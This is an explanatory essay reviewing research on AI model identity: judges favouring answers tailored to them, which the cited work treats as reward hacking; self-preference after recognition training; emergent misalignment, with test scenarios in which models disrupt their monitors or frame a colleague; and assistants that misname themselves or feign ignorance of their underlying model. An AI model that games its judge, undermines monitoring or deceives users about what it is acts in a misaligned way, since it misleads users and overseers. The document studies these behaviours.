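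Telling the guiding agent which model its partner was usually helped. The accuracy of weaker partners such as Mistral 7B rose by up to 10%, apparently because the guidance became more structured. Stronger partners, which needed less help, showed almost no change. Guidance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked about equally well whether or not the partner was named. A developer who hides every name loses this benefit, but may be able to get it by describing the partner's abilities instead. "Your partner is a small model that makes arithmetic mistakes" is probably more useful to the agent than "Your partner is Mistral 7B", and it doesn't name a model family that the agent might favor.

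The same ability is a problem when the other model is a judge. In a second experiment, a model answered each question twice, once knowing which model would judge the answers and once not knowing. The judge then chose between the two. In 19 of the 25 pairings of writer and judge, the judge chose the answer written for it more often than the other. The effect was strongest when Claude models wrote for a DeepSeek judge. In those pairings, the answer written for the judge won 79% of the decided comparisons (3.76 wins per loss). As a writer, however, DeepSeek mostly did no better, or did worse, when it knew which model would judge.

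*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* treats this as a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to satisfy the scoring method instead of doing the task well. That may be right, but the experiment had no outside assessment of the answers, and knowing the reader might have made some of them better by any standard. Most discussions of blinding are about hiding the author's identity, but this result suggests hiding the judge's identity from the author as well. Evaluators can easily avoid the risk this way, since a contestant doesn't need to know who the judge is.

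### Playing against a copy

If agents side with others that share their label, telling them that they are all the same model might make them cooperate. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally:

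payoff = (10 − own contribution) + 1.6 × total contributions / 2

Each player earns 16 points in the round if both contribute everything and 10 if both keep everything. But a player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so it does better by keeping its points, whatever the other does. A player that expects its opponent to make the same choice should instead contribute everything, because the realistic outcomes are then 16 each or 10 each.

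In the first study, GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the name of the model reading the prompt. The effect of the name depended on the other instructions. When told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave about 2 points less per round if the prompt said its opponent was GPT-4o. When told to maximise its own score, it gave 1.2 to 3.0 points more.

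The pattern weakened and partly reversed when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and stopped asking for reasons. GPT-4o's contributions still fell under the collective instruction, but by one point or less. Under the selfish instruction, they mostly fell slightly instead of rising.

A third study had four real copies of one model play each game. When told that the other players were copies of itself, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more under the collective instruction. Llama also contributed more under that instruction, but less under the instruction to be selfish. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly.

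Something other than identity may explain these results. The prompt included the opponent's name but not the model's own. GPT-4o could conclude that it was playing a copy only if it already took itself to be GPT-4o, and it has misidentified itself as Claude when used without a system prompt. Long and Teplica also compared the model's own name only with "another AI agent", so any well-known model's name might have had the same effect. Telling GPT-4o that it faces Gemini would test this.

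## Training that strengthens or scrambles a model's self-knowledge

Unlike a prompt or a label, fine-tuning changes the model itself, so researchers can use it to make a model better or worse at recognising its own writing and see what else changes. Two lines of work have done this, and their results seem to conflict over whether better self-recognition is desirable. In one, models that learn to recognise their own summaries also come to prefer them, which is bad in a judge. In the other, similar training can make a model less likely to turn harmful after it learns from bad data.

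### Recognition and preference rise together

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own news summaries. Each training example contained an article and two summaries of it, one by the model and one by a person or another model. The model had to answer "1" or "2" to identify its own. The researchers trained some versions on only two or ten examples and others on 500.

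Each version then judged summaries of 500 new articles. The researchers asked which summary it had written and, separately, which it preferred. Both scores are the average probability that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference. Control versions learned to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. The table gives GPT-3.5's scores on two collections of articles, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each version was trained and tested on the same collection.

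| GPT-3.5's training | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Own summaries, 10 examples | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.587 | 0.487 |
| Own summaries, 500 examples | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Readability | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Length | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

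The two scores were within 0.1 of each other in every version of GPT-3.5, including the controls. Training on 500 examples from one collection also raised both scores on the other, to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Llama 2's results are much less orderly. According to the paper, both models passed 90% accuracy after 500 examples, but in its full results, the Llama versions with that much training average between 0.454 and 0.793 on recognition. The lowest is below the untrained model's 0.514. One control version that learned to answer "1" every time should score exactly 0.5, because each pair appears in both orders, but it scored 0.949 on CNN articles. Something in Llama's training or scoring probably went wrong.

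### Whether recognition causes the preference

Panickssery and colleagues read the pattern as evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, since when they changed recognition directly, preference changed with it. The control versions fell on the same line, and the researchers took this to mean that fine-tuning had not introduced a confounding effect.

Panickssery and colleagues also considered the reverse explanation, that a model recognises its summaries because they are better. If training had improved the summaries, judges should have preferred the newer ones, but they gave them an average preference score of only 0.46. In a separate test without training, the researchers labelled the summaries with source names. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with true names and 0.32 with the names swapped, though on CNN articles it only fell from 0.94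 to 0.89. In the first version of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that their experiments support the causal claim but do not fully validate it.

The control results could also arise without self-preference. The two questions have nearly the same wording, and both ask for just "1" or "2", so fine-tuning may have taught GPT-3.5 a single rule for choosing between summaries, which it applied to both questions. Suppose GPT-3.5's CNN summaries are usually shorter than the others. A version that had learned to pick the longer summary would choose the other one both when asked which it wrote and when asked which it prefers, which would produce scores like 0.169 and 0.188. Recognition training could similarly teach a rule that picks GPT-3.5's style. The two scores would then move together even if the model didn't favour summaries for being its own.

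Later work on confounds casts more doubt on self-preference before training than on the change in preference after it. Davidson and colleagues found that untrained models tend to claim the better text as their own, which can link recognition to preference without any favouritism. With the control that Roytburg and colleagues added, GPT-3.5's surplus of votes for its own inferior summaries was negative, at about −20 points on XSUM and −22 on CNN, so these data show little sign of unfair self-preference before training. But neither finding explains why the preference changed after training, because the summaries were the same and only the judge had changed.

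### Moving the preference to another model's text

A better test of causation is to train a model to identify text it didn't write as its own. If a judge favours text because it identifies that text as its own, its preference should shift accordingly. St. Amand and colleagues tried this with 100 training examples per kind of text. Each trained model then ranked its own answers among those of other models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions.

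After training to recognize their own replies in pairs of chat replies, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly ranked its own lower. The researchers then trained GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as its own, and it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. They also trained Qwen to identify a larger GPT-OSS model's text as its own, and it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

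This is the best evidence so far that recognition training can cause favouritism. The judges had to rank a whole list, so a habit of answering "1" or "2" can't easily explain the result. But such a habit might explain why Llama, after training, chose its own text much more often in pairs but didn't rank it higher in a list.

The experiment lacks a control in which another copy of GPT-OSS is trained to identify Qwen's text *as Qwen's*. GPT-OSS learned to choose Qwen's text when asked about authorship, and it may have simply carried that preference over to ranking answers. If the control copy also ranked Qwen's answers higher than before, the preference would not depend on the model's belief about which model it is. The study also didn't check whether the new rankings were more or less accurate than the old ones.

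### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may give manipulative advice or endorse harmful ideologies in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Developers and their customers often fine-tune models on narrow data, so they want an easy way to prevent this.

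Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tested recognition training as a defence in GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B. The two open models were trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or unpopular aesthetic preferences. The aesthetic preferences sound harmless, but training on them also causes emergent misalignment. In the main tests, GPT-4.1 was trained only on these preferences.

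The recognition training used 2,000 pairs of news summaries, following the format of Panickssery and colleagues. Each pair had one summary by the model and one by Claude 2.1, and the model had to pick its own. For comparison, other copies of the model trained on equally large sets of correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions. Models received this training either after the bad data, to test whether it could reverse the damage, or before, to test whether it could prevent it.

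The misalignment score is a plain average of four measures, and higher is worse. Two are the error rate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, and the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. The other two use scenarios to test whether the model would disrupt the systems that monitor it or frame a human colleague to gain power.

### Repairing a model and protecting one

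Recognition training repaired most of the damage that bad data had done to GPT-4.1, but it had no special advantage over the other three kinds of later training. The bad data had raised the model's average misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49, and all four kinds of training brought it down to between 0.05 and 0.08. Recognition training left the most TruthfulQA errors (0.25, against 0.12 to 0.15 for the others). On Qwen, it was the weakest of the four. On Seed, it beat training on general knowledge for all three kinds of bad data, but training on correct advice did best overall.

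Tagade and colleagues suggest that a repair works by restoring an ability that the bad data had damaged. They tested this by training Qwen to count words. This training reduced misalignment in the versions of Qwen that had become worse at counting after training on the aesthetic preferences or the financial advice. It had no effect on the version trained on the medical advice, which had become slightly better at counting.

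The training data give another reason to doubt that self-knowledge repaired the model. Each model trained on summaries written by its current version, so the misaligned GPT-4.1 learned to recognise the misaligned GPT-4.1's writing. If this training had taught the model who it was, it should have entrenched the misaligned character.

Recognition training did better as protection. On GPT-4.1, every kind of earlier training lowered average misalignment, but only recognition training lowered all four measures. Training on correct financial and medical advice, for example, increased TruthfulQA errors. On Qwen, recognition training gave the lowest average for aesthetic preferences and financial advice, while earlier training on correct advice gave a worse result than no protection in the financial case. On Seed, recognition training did best for aesthetic preferences and medical advice but worse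 than correct medical advice in the financial case. It was the most consistent defence and the only one that never made results substantially worse, although the paper's heading describes its advantage as mild.

A related experiment was less encouraging. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious while still identifying as an AI. Doing this before training on the bad data hardly changed how often the model gave harmful answers. So training that deals with a model's identity doesn't automatically protect it, and picking summaries may help for some reason unrelated to identity.

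### Random authorship labels

Tagade and colleagues also tested what they call identity-confusion training, which uses the same 2,000 pairs but assigns the "correct" answer at random. This pushes a model's recognition towards chance. On Qwen and Seed, it increased the misalignment caused by bad data, whether it came before or after training on that data. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every version of GPT-4.1 that had received both identity-confusion training and the bad data, so the researchers could not measure those versions.

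They conclude that a disturbed identity contributes to misalignment and is not just a by-product of it. The result rules out the idea that any extra training on news summaries is protective. But random labels also teach a model that its answers needn't relate to the text it is given. A control with random answers to a neutral question, such as which summary is longer, would show whether authorship matters, but the study didn't include one. Panickssery and colleagues did train models to answer at random, but didn't test them for misalignment.

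### Answers to "Who are you?"

Training on bad data can also change the name a model gives. Tagade and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. They counted how many answers contained the right model or developer name, and grouped the answers by similarity in meaning. The original models' answers formed one or two groups. After training on the bad data, most models often failed to name themselves correctly, and their answers could split into dozens of groups.

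Recognition also fell to about chance in every case except Seed with aesthetic preferences. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code could no longer pick out its own summaries but still gave its name reliably, so a developer who checked it by asking its name would miss the problem. Its answers about itself became unstable only when the prompt also told it to reply as a Python string, a format close to its training data.

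Tagade and colleagues interpret this as the model losing a stable character rather than gaining a new, evil one. They found that interventions targeting the model's self-image worked less well on the insecure-code version, whose answers had stayed intact. One such intervention mixes the model's ordinary statements about itself into the bad data. On GPT-4.1 with aesthetic preferences, it worked better than mixing in harmless instructions. But a fresh GPT-4.1 trained on a misaligned copy's statements about itself became slightly more misaligned than one trained directly on the bad data.

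One of their results casts some doubt on the idea that a firm identity protects a model. Qwen's software adds a system prompt beginning "You are Qwen" whenever the training data doesn't include one. When the researchers removed this line during training on bad data, the model was less misaligned in all three cases, and in the financial case its misalignment fell by more than half. They suggest that bad data does harm by disrupting a model's settled character, so a model without one has less to disrupt. If so, giving a model a clear identity creates the weakness that recognition training then protects against.

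The prompt may matter for a more ordinary reason. If the model learns to give bad advice under the line "You are Qwen" and the test uses the same line, the line can cue the bad advice. Leaving the line out of training weakens the link between the bad behaviour and the test conditions. Replacing it with an equally constant line that doesn't name anyone would help to tell these explanations apart.

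### How misaligned models describe themselves

In other studies from 2026, researchers asked misaligned models about their character instead of their name. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and later on correct versions of the same material. Across 15 models, those that behaved worse rated themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

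However, the models' ratings overstated their recovery. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after the corrective training, while their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The gap arose mainly because the two smaller models kept giving harmful answers while describing themselves as much improved.

Weckauff and colleagues then found that whether a model describes its own behaviour accurately depends on the kind of bad data it was trained on. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds and asked each version whether a description of a well-behaved AI or a harmful AI fitted it better. Versions trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the harmful description 96% to 100% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved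 one. Yet when these last three answered each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively.

The same models also had to pick out their own answers from pairs with one harmful and one harmless answer. The version trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The version trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. Both seem to have chosen the answer that fitted their description of themselves, whether or not they had written it.

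Tagade and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 32B on financial and medical advice, and most of their misaligned models gave inconsistent answers about who they were. Yet Weckauff and colleagues, using the same two kinds of data, found a model that consistently called itself harmful. A model may therefore describe its character consistently even when it no longer gives a consistent name.

Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that both changes occur. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared the activity inside four open-weight models before and after bad training. Patterns related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm grew stronger, while those related to the assistant's identity grew weaker. By adjusting single patterns, the researchers could make a normal model misaligned or return a misaligned one to near-normal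 behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad data can both shift the assistant towards a darker character and damage the model's ability to keep characters apart.

### Do the two effects occur in the same model?

The two lines of work are compatible because they measure different things. A model could become a more biased judge and also be harder to corrupt. The size of this trade-off matters to developers, but no published study appears to have measured self-preference and misalignment in the same fine-tuned models. Tagade and colleagues tested honesty and behaviour but not judging.

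The missing experiment would be fairly easy, since both lines of research use nearly the same recognition training and Shi Feng of George Washington University co-authored all three main papers. Someone could have the protected versions of GPT-4.1, Qwen and Seed rank AlpacaEval answers. If one underlying sense of self produces both effects, the versions least affected by bad data should also favour their own answers most. If there is no such pattern, the protection probably comes from something else, and a developer might be able to get it without the bias.

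The first line also leads to a prediction about misaligned models. Their ability to recognise their own work falls to about chance, so if recognition drives self-preference, they should favour that work less than they did before becoming misaligned. A model could then become fairer in this respect while getting worse in almost every other.

The link between recognition training and self-preference has held in two studies and several models, but not consistently in the small Llama models. The evidence for the protective effect comes from one study, where the effect varied with the model and the data. None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026, so the size of both effects in current models is unknown.

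### Is picking out one's own summaries self-knowledge?

Tagade and colleagues leave open whether the training teaches a model about itself, and argue that it can be useful whatever it teaches. But the answer affects what their results mean. In their pairs, the other summary always came from Claude 2.1, so a model could succeed by learning to recognize Claude 2.1's prose and choosing the other summary, without learning anything about itself. They regard the arbitrary choice of Claude 2.1 as a strength because the training worked anyway, but that would be more convincing if they had also used summaries from other models for comparison.

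St. Amand and colleagues provide a stronger reason for doubt. In their study, GPT-OSS learned to claim Qwen's text as its own, and this false claim carried over to new question formats and new kinds of text, much as true recognition did. Good performance on unfamiliar examples therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the truth about itself. The training seems to teach a model to claim a particular style, whether or not that style is its own.

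Even before recognition training, models have some of what real self-knowledge requires. G. and Lindsey showed that large models are more certain of the next word when they read their own text, and recognition training might teach a model to report this signal. A model that used the signal would be comparing a text with its own tendencies, which is closer to knowing itself than memorising a description of its style.

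To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change how the model writes after recognition training, for example by fine-tuning it to use short, plain sentences. They could then ask it to pick its own work from its old and new summaries. A model that had memorised a style would still pick the old summaries, while one that relied on its current tendencies would pick the new ones.

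## What models tell users about their identity, and the rules on it

People who want to know which model they are talking to often ask it. In 2026 a researcher tested how reliable the answers are by giving 190 models prompts such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself", with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a name other than their official one at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Across all models, about 8% of answers gave a wrong name.

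These figures are compatible because each model had many chances to slip. The researcher asked eight questions in eight languages, five times each, which makes 320 answers per model. Suppose a model gives a wrong name in only 0.3% of its answers. If the answers are independent, its chance of at least one slip is

1 − 0.997³²⁰ ≈ 0.62

The 60% figure sounds much worse than it is. A few models get their names wrong very often, which pulls the overall average far above the median. The worst, Perceptron Mk1, got its name wrong 88% of the time.

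The researcher checked the models for hidden system prompts, because companies that host models sometimes add instructions, which may include a name. The message "hi" should come to no more than about ten tokens, so a higher count indicates hidden text. Of the 238 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, 180 passed this check, and the researcher ran ten more without a hosting company. GPT-4o mini then extracted the name from each answer.

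Models got their identity wrong least often in English and most often in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 got its name wrong only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models often got theirs wrong in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. A developer who tests a model in only one language could easily miss these errors.

The wrong name was usually ChatGPT or Claude. For three versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2, between 95% and 100% of the wrong names were Claude, whereas Perceptron's were spread over more than a dozen models. This suggests that Kimi learned a particular wrong identity and that Perceptron has no settled one. Kimi's error is arguably worse for users, because asking again to check will probably produce the same wrong answer.

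*Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier sweep of 102 models in English and Chinese, found that Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one answer and credited DeepSeek as its developer in another. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate of misidentification, 77%, although this sweep also counted names that appeared only in a model's written reasoning.

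Some of these models readily changed their answer when the questioner suggested their real name. Qwen3.5 Plus, which had named Google as its maker, corrected itself at once. Kimi K2.5 expressed doubt in one run, and in another it conceded that it could not inspect its own weights to check.

Leading questions are also unreliable. In the larger sweep, models were asked whether they were any of ten well-known models or three invented ones. They most often answered yes to Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none answered yes to Mistral or Llama, so models evidently don't answer yes to just any name, but a "yes" to "Are you Claude?" is still weak evidence that the model is Claude.

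Persistent questioning produces many more errors. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used one Gemini model to question 16 models indirectly, with up to three follow-ups, and another Gemini model to judge the answers. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. Most of the wrong claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Many of the prompts asked the model to deduce its answer, so some of these claims may be guesses, and the rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

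The comparison between versions is more useful because the questions were the same. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5 Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6 Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identity, but they could not confirm this.

### Where the wrong names come from

One likely cause is ordinary training text. A model learns to behave as an AI assistant, and if few of its training examples contain its own name, it will probably use the name that assistants have in the rest of its data. For a while after ChatGPT's release, that name was nearly always ChatGPT. More recent text also mentions other well-known assistants, and the most prominent one depends on the language. This would explain why Claude calls itself DeepSeek or Qwen in Chinese.

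Another possible explanation is distillation. If a developer trains a model on Claude's replies and some of them include "I'm Claude", the new model may learn the name. Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale, through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot makes Kimi, so the accusation is consistent with Kimi's tendency to call itself Claude, though it is only an accusation, and Anthropic is a competitor.

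A missing system prompt can also be part of the explanation. GPT-4o could mistake itself for Claude when used through the API, but in the ChatGPT app it consistently corrected Lehr and colleagues when they asked which version of Claude it was. The missing prompt only explains why nothing corrected the error, though. The name "Claude" must have come from the model's training or from the question itself.

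Other causes are less common. Harmful fine-tuning can make a model give many different accounts of who it is. The hosting service may also matter, because Claude Opus 4.8 got its name wrong significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's API. The sweep did not establish why.

### Why a wrong name doesn't prove copying

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come close to treating a model's wrong name as proof that it was distilled from another model. They used adversarial prompts to make models contradict their official identities, and they read a high rate of contradictions as a sign of distillation.

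Lee and colleagues compared base models with the chat models built from them. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B claimed a false identity in about 21% of attempts and the chat version in none. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from about 29% to 8%. They conclude that base models are more heavily distilled. I don't think this follows, because a chat model starts from the base model's weights and so has already learned from all the same text. More likely, chat training taught the models their names.

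If so, the test partly measures how well a developer taught a model its name. A developer that copied nothing could score badly because it left the name out of its training data, and one that copied a great deal could score well after adding a few hundred examples with the right name. The large drop between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 is therefore not evidence that Moonshot stopped using another company's outputs, if it ever used them.

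Lee and colleagues also had a judge rate how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74. This is better evidence than the name a model gives itself, because a developer can't change it by adding a few training examples. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, and its score rose with each pass through the data, which confirms that copying can raise the score. But models could also resemble each other because they learned from the same public text or their developers rewarded the same style.

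A model can give the wrong name without having been distilled from the system it names. According to a commenter on *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, some models whose training text predates 2022, and whose chat training included no name, will claim to be Siri or Alexa, though nobody supposes they were distilled from Siri. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) asked whether wrong names come from reuse of another model, copying or simple error, and noted that limited public information makes it hard to tell. The developer's training records could settle the question in a particular case, but companies rarely publish them.

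### What "Are you ChatGPT?" could get in reply

A model that isn't Claude but says it is because of its training data is mistaken. The case is different if a company has told the model what it is and asked it not to say. Suppose an online shop has an assistant called Ava that runs on an OpenAI model, and the shop says so in the system prompt. A customer asks, "Are you ChatGPT?"

| Ava's reply | Kind of reply | What the customer would take from it |
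|---|---|---|
| "I'm Ava, the shop's AI assistant, and I run on a model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT." | Full answer | Who runs the assistant and whose model it uses |
| "I'm an AI assistant, but I can't say which company's model I use." | Refusal | That Ava is an AI and that the shop is keeping the supplier private |
| "I'm Ava, the shop's assistant!" | Product persona | Ava's name, and perhaps a wrong impression that the answer is no |
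| "I don't know what I run on." | False claim of ignorance | That Ava has no information, which is untrue |
| "No, the shop built its own AI." | False denial | A false belief about who made the model |
| "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic." | Mistake | A different false belief, which nobody intended |

The persona by itself needn't deceive anyone. Many companies build assistants on other companies' models, and a customer who knows this will understand "Ava" as the name of a service. But the name can mislead when a user is asking about the underlying model. "I'm Ava" is an adequate reply to "What's your name?", but in reply to "Are you ChatGPT?" it can easily sound like a no.

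"No" would be true in a narrow sense, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own app and Ava isn't part of it. I would still count it as misleading here, because the customer probably doesn't care about the difference between an app and the model inside it. They may want to know where their messages go or how far to trust the advice. They may also be using "ChatGPT" to mean any chatbot, so an honest reply should at least say whether Ava is a machine.

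"I don't know" is the hardest reply to classify because it can be honest or dishonest. If the shop's prompt had contained only the name Ava, and training had left the model unsure of its maker, "I don't know" would be the best available answer. In the example, Ava's prompt contains the information, so the reply is dishonest. Someone reading the conversation afterwards can't tell which it is without seeing the prompt.

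Refusing to answer can also reveal which model a product uses. Suppose Ava truthfully says no when customers ask whether it is Claude or Gemini, but declines to answer when they ask about ChatGPT. Customers can then infer that it is ChatGPT. To keep the model secret, Ava has to decline every such question, even when a truthful "no" would be harmless.

### What the developers' own rules allow

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to adopt a persona and decline to say which model is behind it. Claude may not claim to be another model or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A business that deploys Claude can't remove these limits with an instruction.

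Anthropic's developer guide *Keep Claude in character* shows how to set up such a persona. Its sample system prompt gives Claude the name "AcmeBot" and describes the assistant's role. In Anthropic's own apps, by contrast, the April 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 includes the model's exact version among facts to use "in case the person asks".

OpenAI's rules give the developer that builds the product more control. The October 27, 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, treats an assistant's identity and model family as facts that it can usually share with users. By default, the assistant shouldn't lie, either by making false statements or by leaving out something that matters. But an explicit instruction from the developer can override this default.

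One of the document's examples closely resembles Ava's case. A company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. The company's instructions tell Fred to say that it doesn't know, or to deflect. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, OpenAI marks the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as compliant. Because the answer is in Fred's prompt, this reply is a false claim of ignorance, not a refusal to answer.

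OpenAI adds that a developer who uses a model to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies. In this example, the model is supposed to follow the instruction, and the developer is responsible for the deception. This approach has some appeal because it avoids making a model police every product that uses it, and a model often can't tell why a company wants something kept private. But users can't trust Fred's "I'm not sure", and they can't tell when a developer has overridden the default.

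The reply in the example stops short of a flat "no". Elsewhere, OpenAI says that when a model has to protect confidential information, refusing to answer is better than lying by omission, which is better than stating a falsehood. "I can't discuss that" would have protected Fred's secret about as well as the reply OpenAI chose. But explicit instructions can override the honesty rule, so a developer could presumably ask for a flat denial too.

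OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false premises. The notes list no change to the rules on hiding an underlying model.

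OpenAI promises more in its own app. When it began sending sensitive conversations to a different model in 2025, it said that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked. So users who ask what they are talking to should get a straight answer from ChatGPT, but may not get one from Fred.

### Rules on favouring the developer

A model that knows who made it could also use that knowledge to promote its maker, and both companies have written rules against this. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight in its advice, except for harm that Claude's own conduct could cause the company. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical article about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

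OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers" as a goal of their own. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading. OpenAI approves a reply saying that the free plan may be enough and rejects one urging the user to pay. In another example, a user asks for a critique of OpenAI's decision not to release all its models openly. The assistant should write the critique, and refusing because OpenAI made the assistant counts as a violation.

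These rules restrict a model's loyalty to its maker, but not to the business using it. OpenAI lets a shop tell its assistant to avoid mentioning other stores and to steer customers towards the shop's own products, so Ava can promote the shop's kettles. Customers will expect a shop's assistant to promote the shop's products, but they may not expect it to have a view about AI companies.

The rules also only state how a company intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the *Model Spec*, and that the document usually describes behaviour up to about three months ahead. Claude models do not always follow Anthropic's rules either. Betley and colleagues found that they leaned towards Anthropic when a user mentioned AI companies. One line naming the model can produce a similar lean.

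### What the law requires

The main legal duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act sets August 2, 2026 as the starting date. The article doesn't require the system to name the model it runs on, so "I'm the shop's AI assistant" would be enough.

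Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to the businesses that build products on them. The shop, or the firm that built Ava for it, is therefore entitled to details about the model, but the Act gives the shop's customers no such right.

American state laws on chatbots make a similar choice:

| Law | When it applies | What people must learn |
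|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (in force since 2019) | Someone uses a bot to mislead people about its being artificial, in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence a vote | That it is a bot |
| Utah's AI law (2024, amended 2025) | A consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person or an AI | That it is generative AI and not a person |
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | A business's chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | That it is not human |
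| New York's companion law (2025) | An AI companion talks with a user | That it is not human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation |
| California's companion law (2026) | A companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human | That it is artificial |

None of these laws would require Ava to name OpenAI. The two companion laws probably don't cover Ava, because they exclude bots that a business uses only for customer service. Utah's law could apply if the customer's question about ChatGPT was clearly a way of asking whether Ava was a machine, but Ava could comply by saying only that it is a machine.

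California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to requiring a name, but only for pictures, video and audio, not text. It requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden information in this content, including the provider's name and the system's name and version. Legislators evidently think the public may need to trace the origin of a realistic image, but they haven't yet taken the same view of who supplies a shopping assistant.

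A false denial could still be unlawful under older rules against deceiving consumers. In the EU, a false statement about a product's commercial origin can be a misleading practice if it is likely to affect a purchase. US federal law similarly prohibits deceptive statements that matter to a consumer's decision. If the shop sold access to Ava as its own exclusive technology and customers paid extra for that, telling them "the shop built its own AI" could create a legal risk. The same statement would matter much less if the assistant only helped people find kettles. In either case, refusing to name the supplier is safer than lying about it.

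### Whether the model itself has to know

The software around a model is usually a more reliable source on which model is running than the model itself. The software has to select a model to send it a message, so it can record exactly which one it used. The model has only its training and the prompt, and either may be out of date. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued with newer models, so a user could ask one model about an answer that a different model had written earlier in the conversation. The same month, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on a larger model, though it did not appear in the model menu.

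A label on the screen can show such changes if the software updates it for every reply. Some products have no screen, so someone talking to Ava by phone can only ask which model is answering. Even with a label, a user won't know which to believe if the model confidently gives a different name. OpenAI points out that the *Model Spec* describes the model and not the whole product. The model and the rest of the product can contradict each other about which model is in use.

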